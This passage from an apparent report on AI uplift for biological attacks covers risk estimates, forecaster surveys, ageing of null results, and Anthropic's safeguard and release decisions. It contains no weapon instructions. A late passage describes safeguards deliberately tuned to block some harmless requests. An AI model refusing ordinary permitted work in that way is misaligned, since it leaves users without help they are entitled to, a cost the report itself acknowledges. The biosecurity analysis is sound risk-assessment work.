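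Motive and capability also affect each other. A project that takes a year and has a 1% chance of success will tempt fewer people than one that takes three months and has a 20% chance. AI could increase the share of attempts that succeed, and it could also increase the number of attempts by making an attack look feasible. Righetti therefore doubles the rate of attempts by graduates in his scenario with an AI coach.

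### From uplift to an estimate of risk

Righetti multiplies the number of people in each group by the share who could succeed, the share who would try, and the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic. In his scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus and also helps people plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group rises from 0.15% to about 1%, which adds 12,000 expected deaths a year.

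The number of people able to carry out such an attack rises elevenfold in this scenario, but the risk rises only about sevenfold, because most of the newcomers are less likely to try than the PhDs. His 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13% a year. Eleven outside reviewers gave slightly lower median estimates, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. Nobody can check the model's final figure against past epidemics of this kind, so the model is useful mainly for showing which assumptions people disagree about.

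The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected a weaker link between uplift and risk. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. When they imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the estimate rose to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift slightly more than doubled the estimated risk. One reason may be that the question included laboratory accidents, which have little to do with what novices can learn from a chatbot.

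After learning that Active Site had found no significant uplift, 65 forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%. A small change seems right for a small trial, though the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, which may have influenced them.

### How results go out of date

A null result usually goes out of date faster than a positive one, because new models tend to be more capable than old ones. A finding that a model didn't help novices in 2025 is weak evidence about a 2026 model, especially since Rodriguez and colleagues found that newer models give better advice on the tasks where the old ones failed. A finding that a model did help is likely to remain relevant to its successors, unless developers add safeguards or novices no longer need the help.

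The tools around a model also improve, as do its users' skills. Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts were concerned about a growing gap between what evaluations can demonstrate and what the most advanced systems can do. The experts also thought a credible baseline was hard to set because biological work varies and relies on tacit knowledge.

The baseline matters because uplift can fall while danger rises. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI and 10% succeed with it. Then someone publishes a better guide, and 10% succeed with or without AI. The uplift has fallen from five percentage points to zero, but twice as many people can now do the task without AI. Something like this may have happened in gunmaking when the FGC-9's long manual replaced the sparse instructions of earlier designs.

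METR considers the success rate without AI one of the most valuable results of Active Site's trial, because experts had disagreed so much about what novices could do. That rate will probably change more slowly than the models do, and researchers can compare later trials with it if they keep the tasks the same.

### How developers and governments use the findings

Developers often have to decide how to release a model before the evidence about its risks is clear. In 2025, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people make biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). That summer, novices in Active Site's trial used Opus 4 and other models without a significant gain on the core tasks. This doesn't show the decision was wrong, because the trial was too small to rule out a worrying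 effect and its results came months after the release.

A company's rule for using safeguards can matter more than the trial result. After Active Site's result, a company that adds safeguards only once somebody proves uplift would have added none, while one that uses them until it can rule out serious uplift would have kept them. The stricter rule makes sense when a missed danger would do far more harm than a false alarm, but false alarms do some harm too. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that they would sometimes block harmless requests.

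Anthropic's decisions in 2026 have concerned the two thresholds in its scaling policy. CB-1 covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and CB-2 covers models that could replace rare specialists. Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though it called the CB-2 judgement much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

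Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It still released the model, but because of the findings it gave direct access only to vetted people and organisations, and kept the previous biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use. Anthropic already assumes that its best models can help people with basic training, so its most borderline decisions are now about whether the models can help experts.

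The laws on safety evaluations don't require uplift studies, so companies largely decide for themselves what counts as too much uplift. Gounder points out that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five cases it disclosed, and that the law provides no guardrails against the kind of use in those cases.

Governments could still use uplift findings in their planning. Righetti thinks an AI coach as capable as the one in his scenario would move attacks by lone individuals into a more serious category under a system like Britain's National Risk Register, which ranks threats by likelihood and harm. Security agencies may also have private information about how many people attempt such attacks. Companies need that number to estimate risk but can't learn it from an uplift trial.
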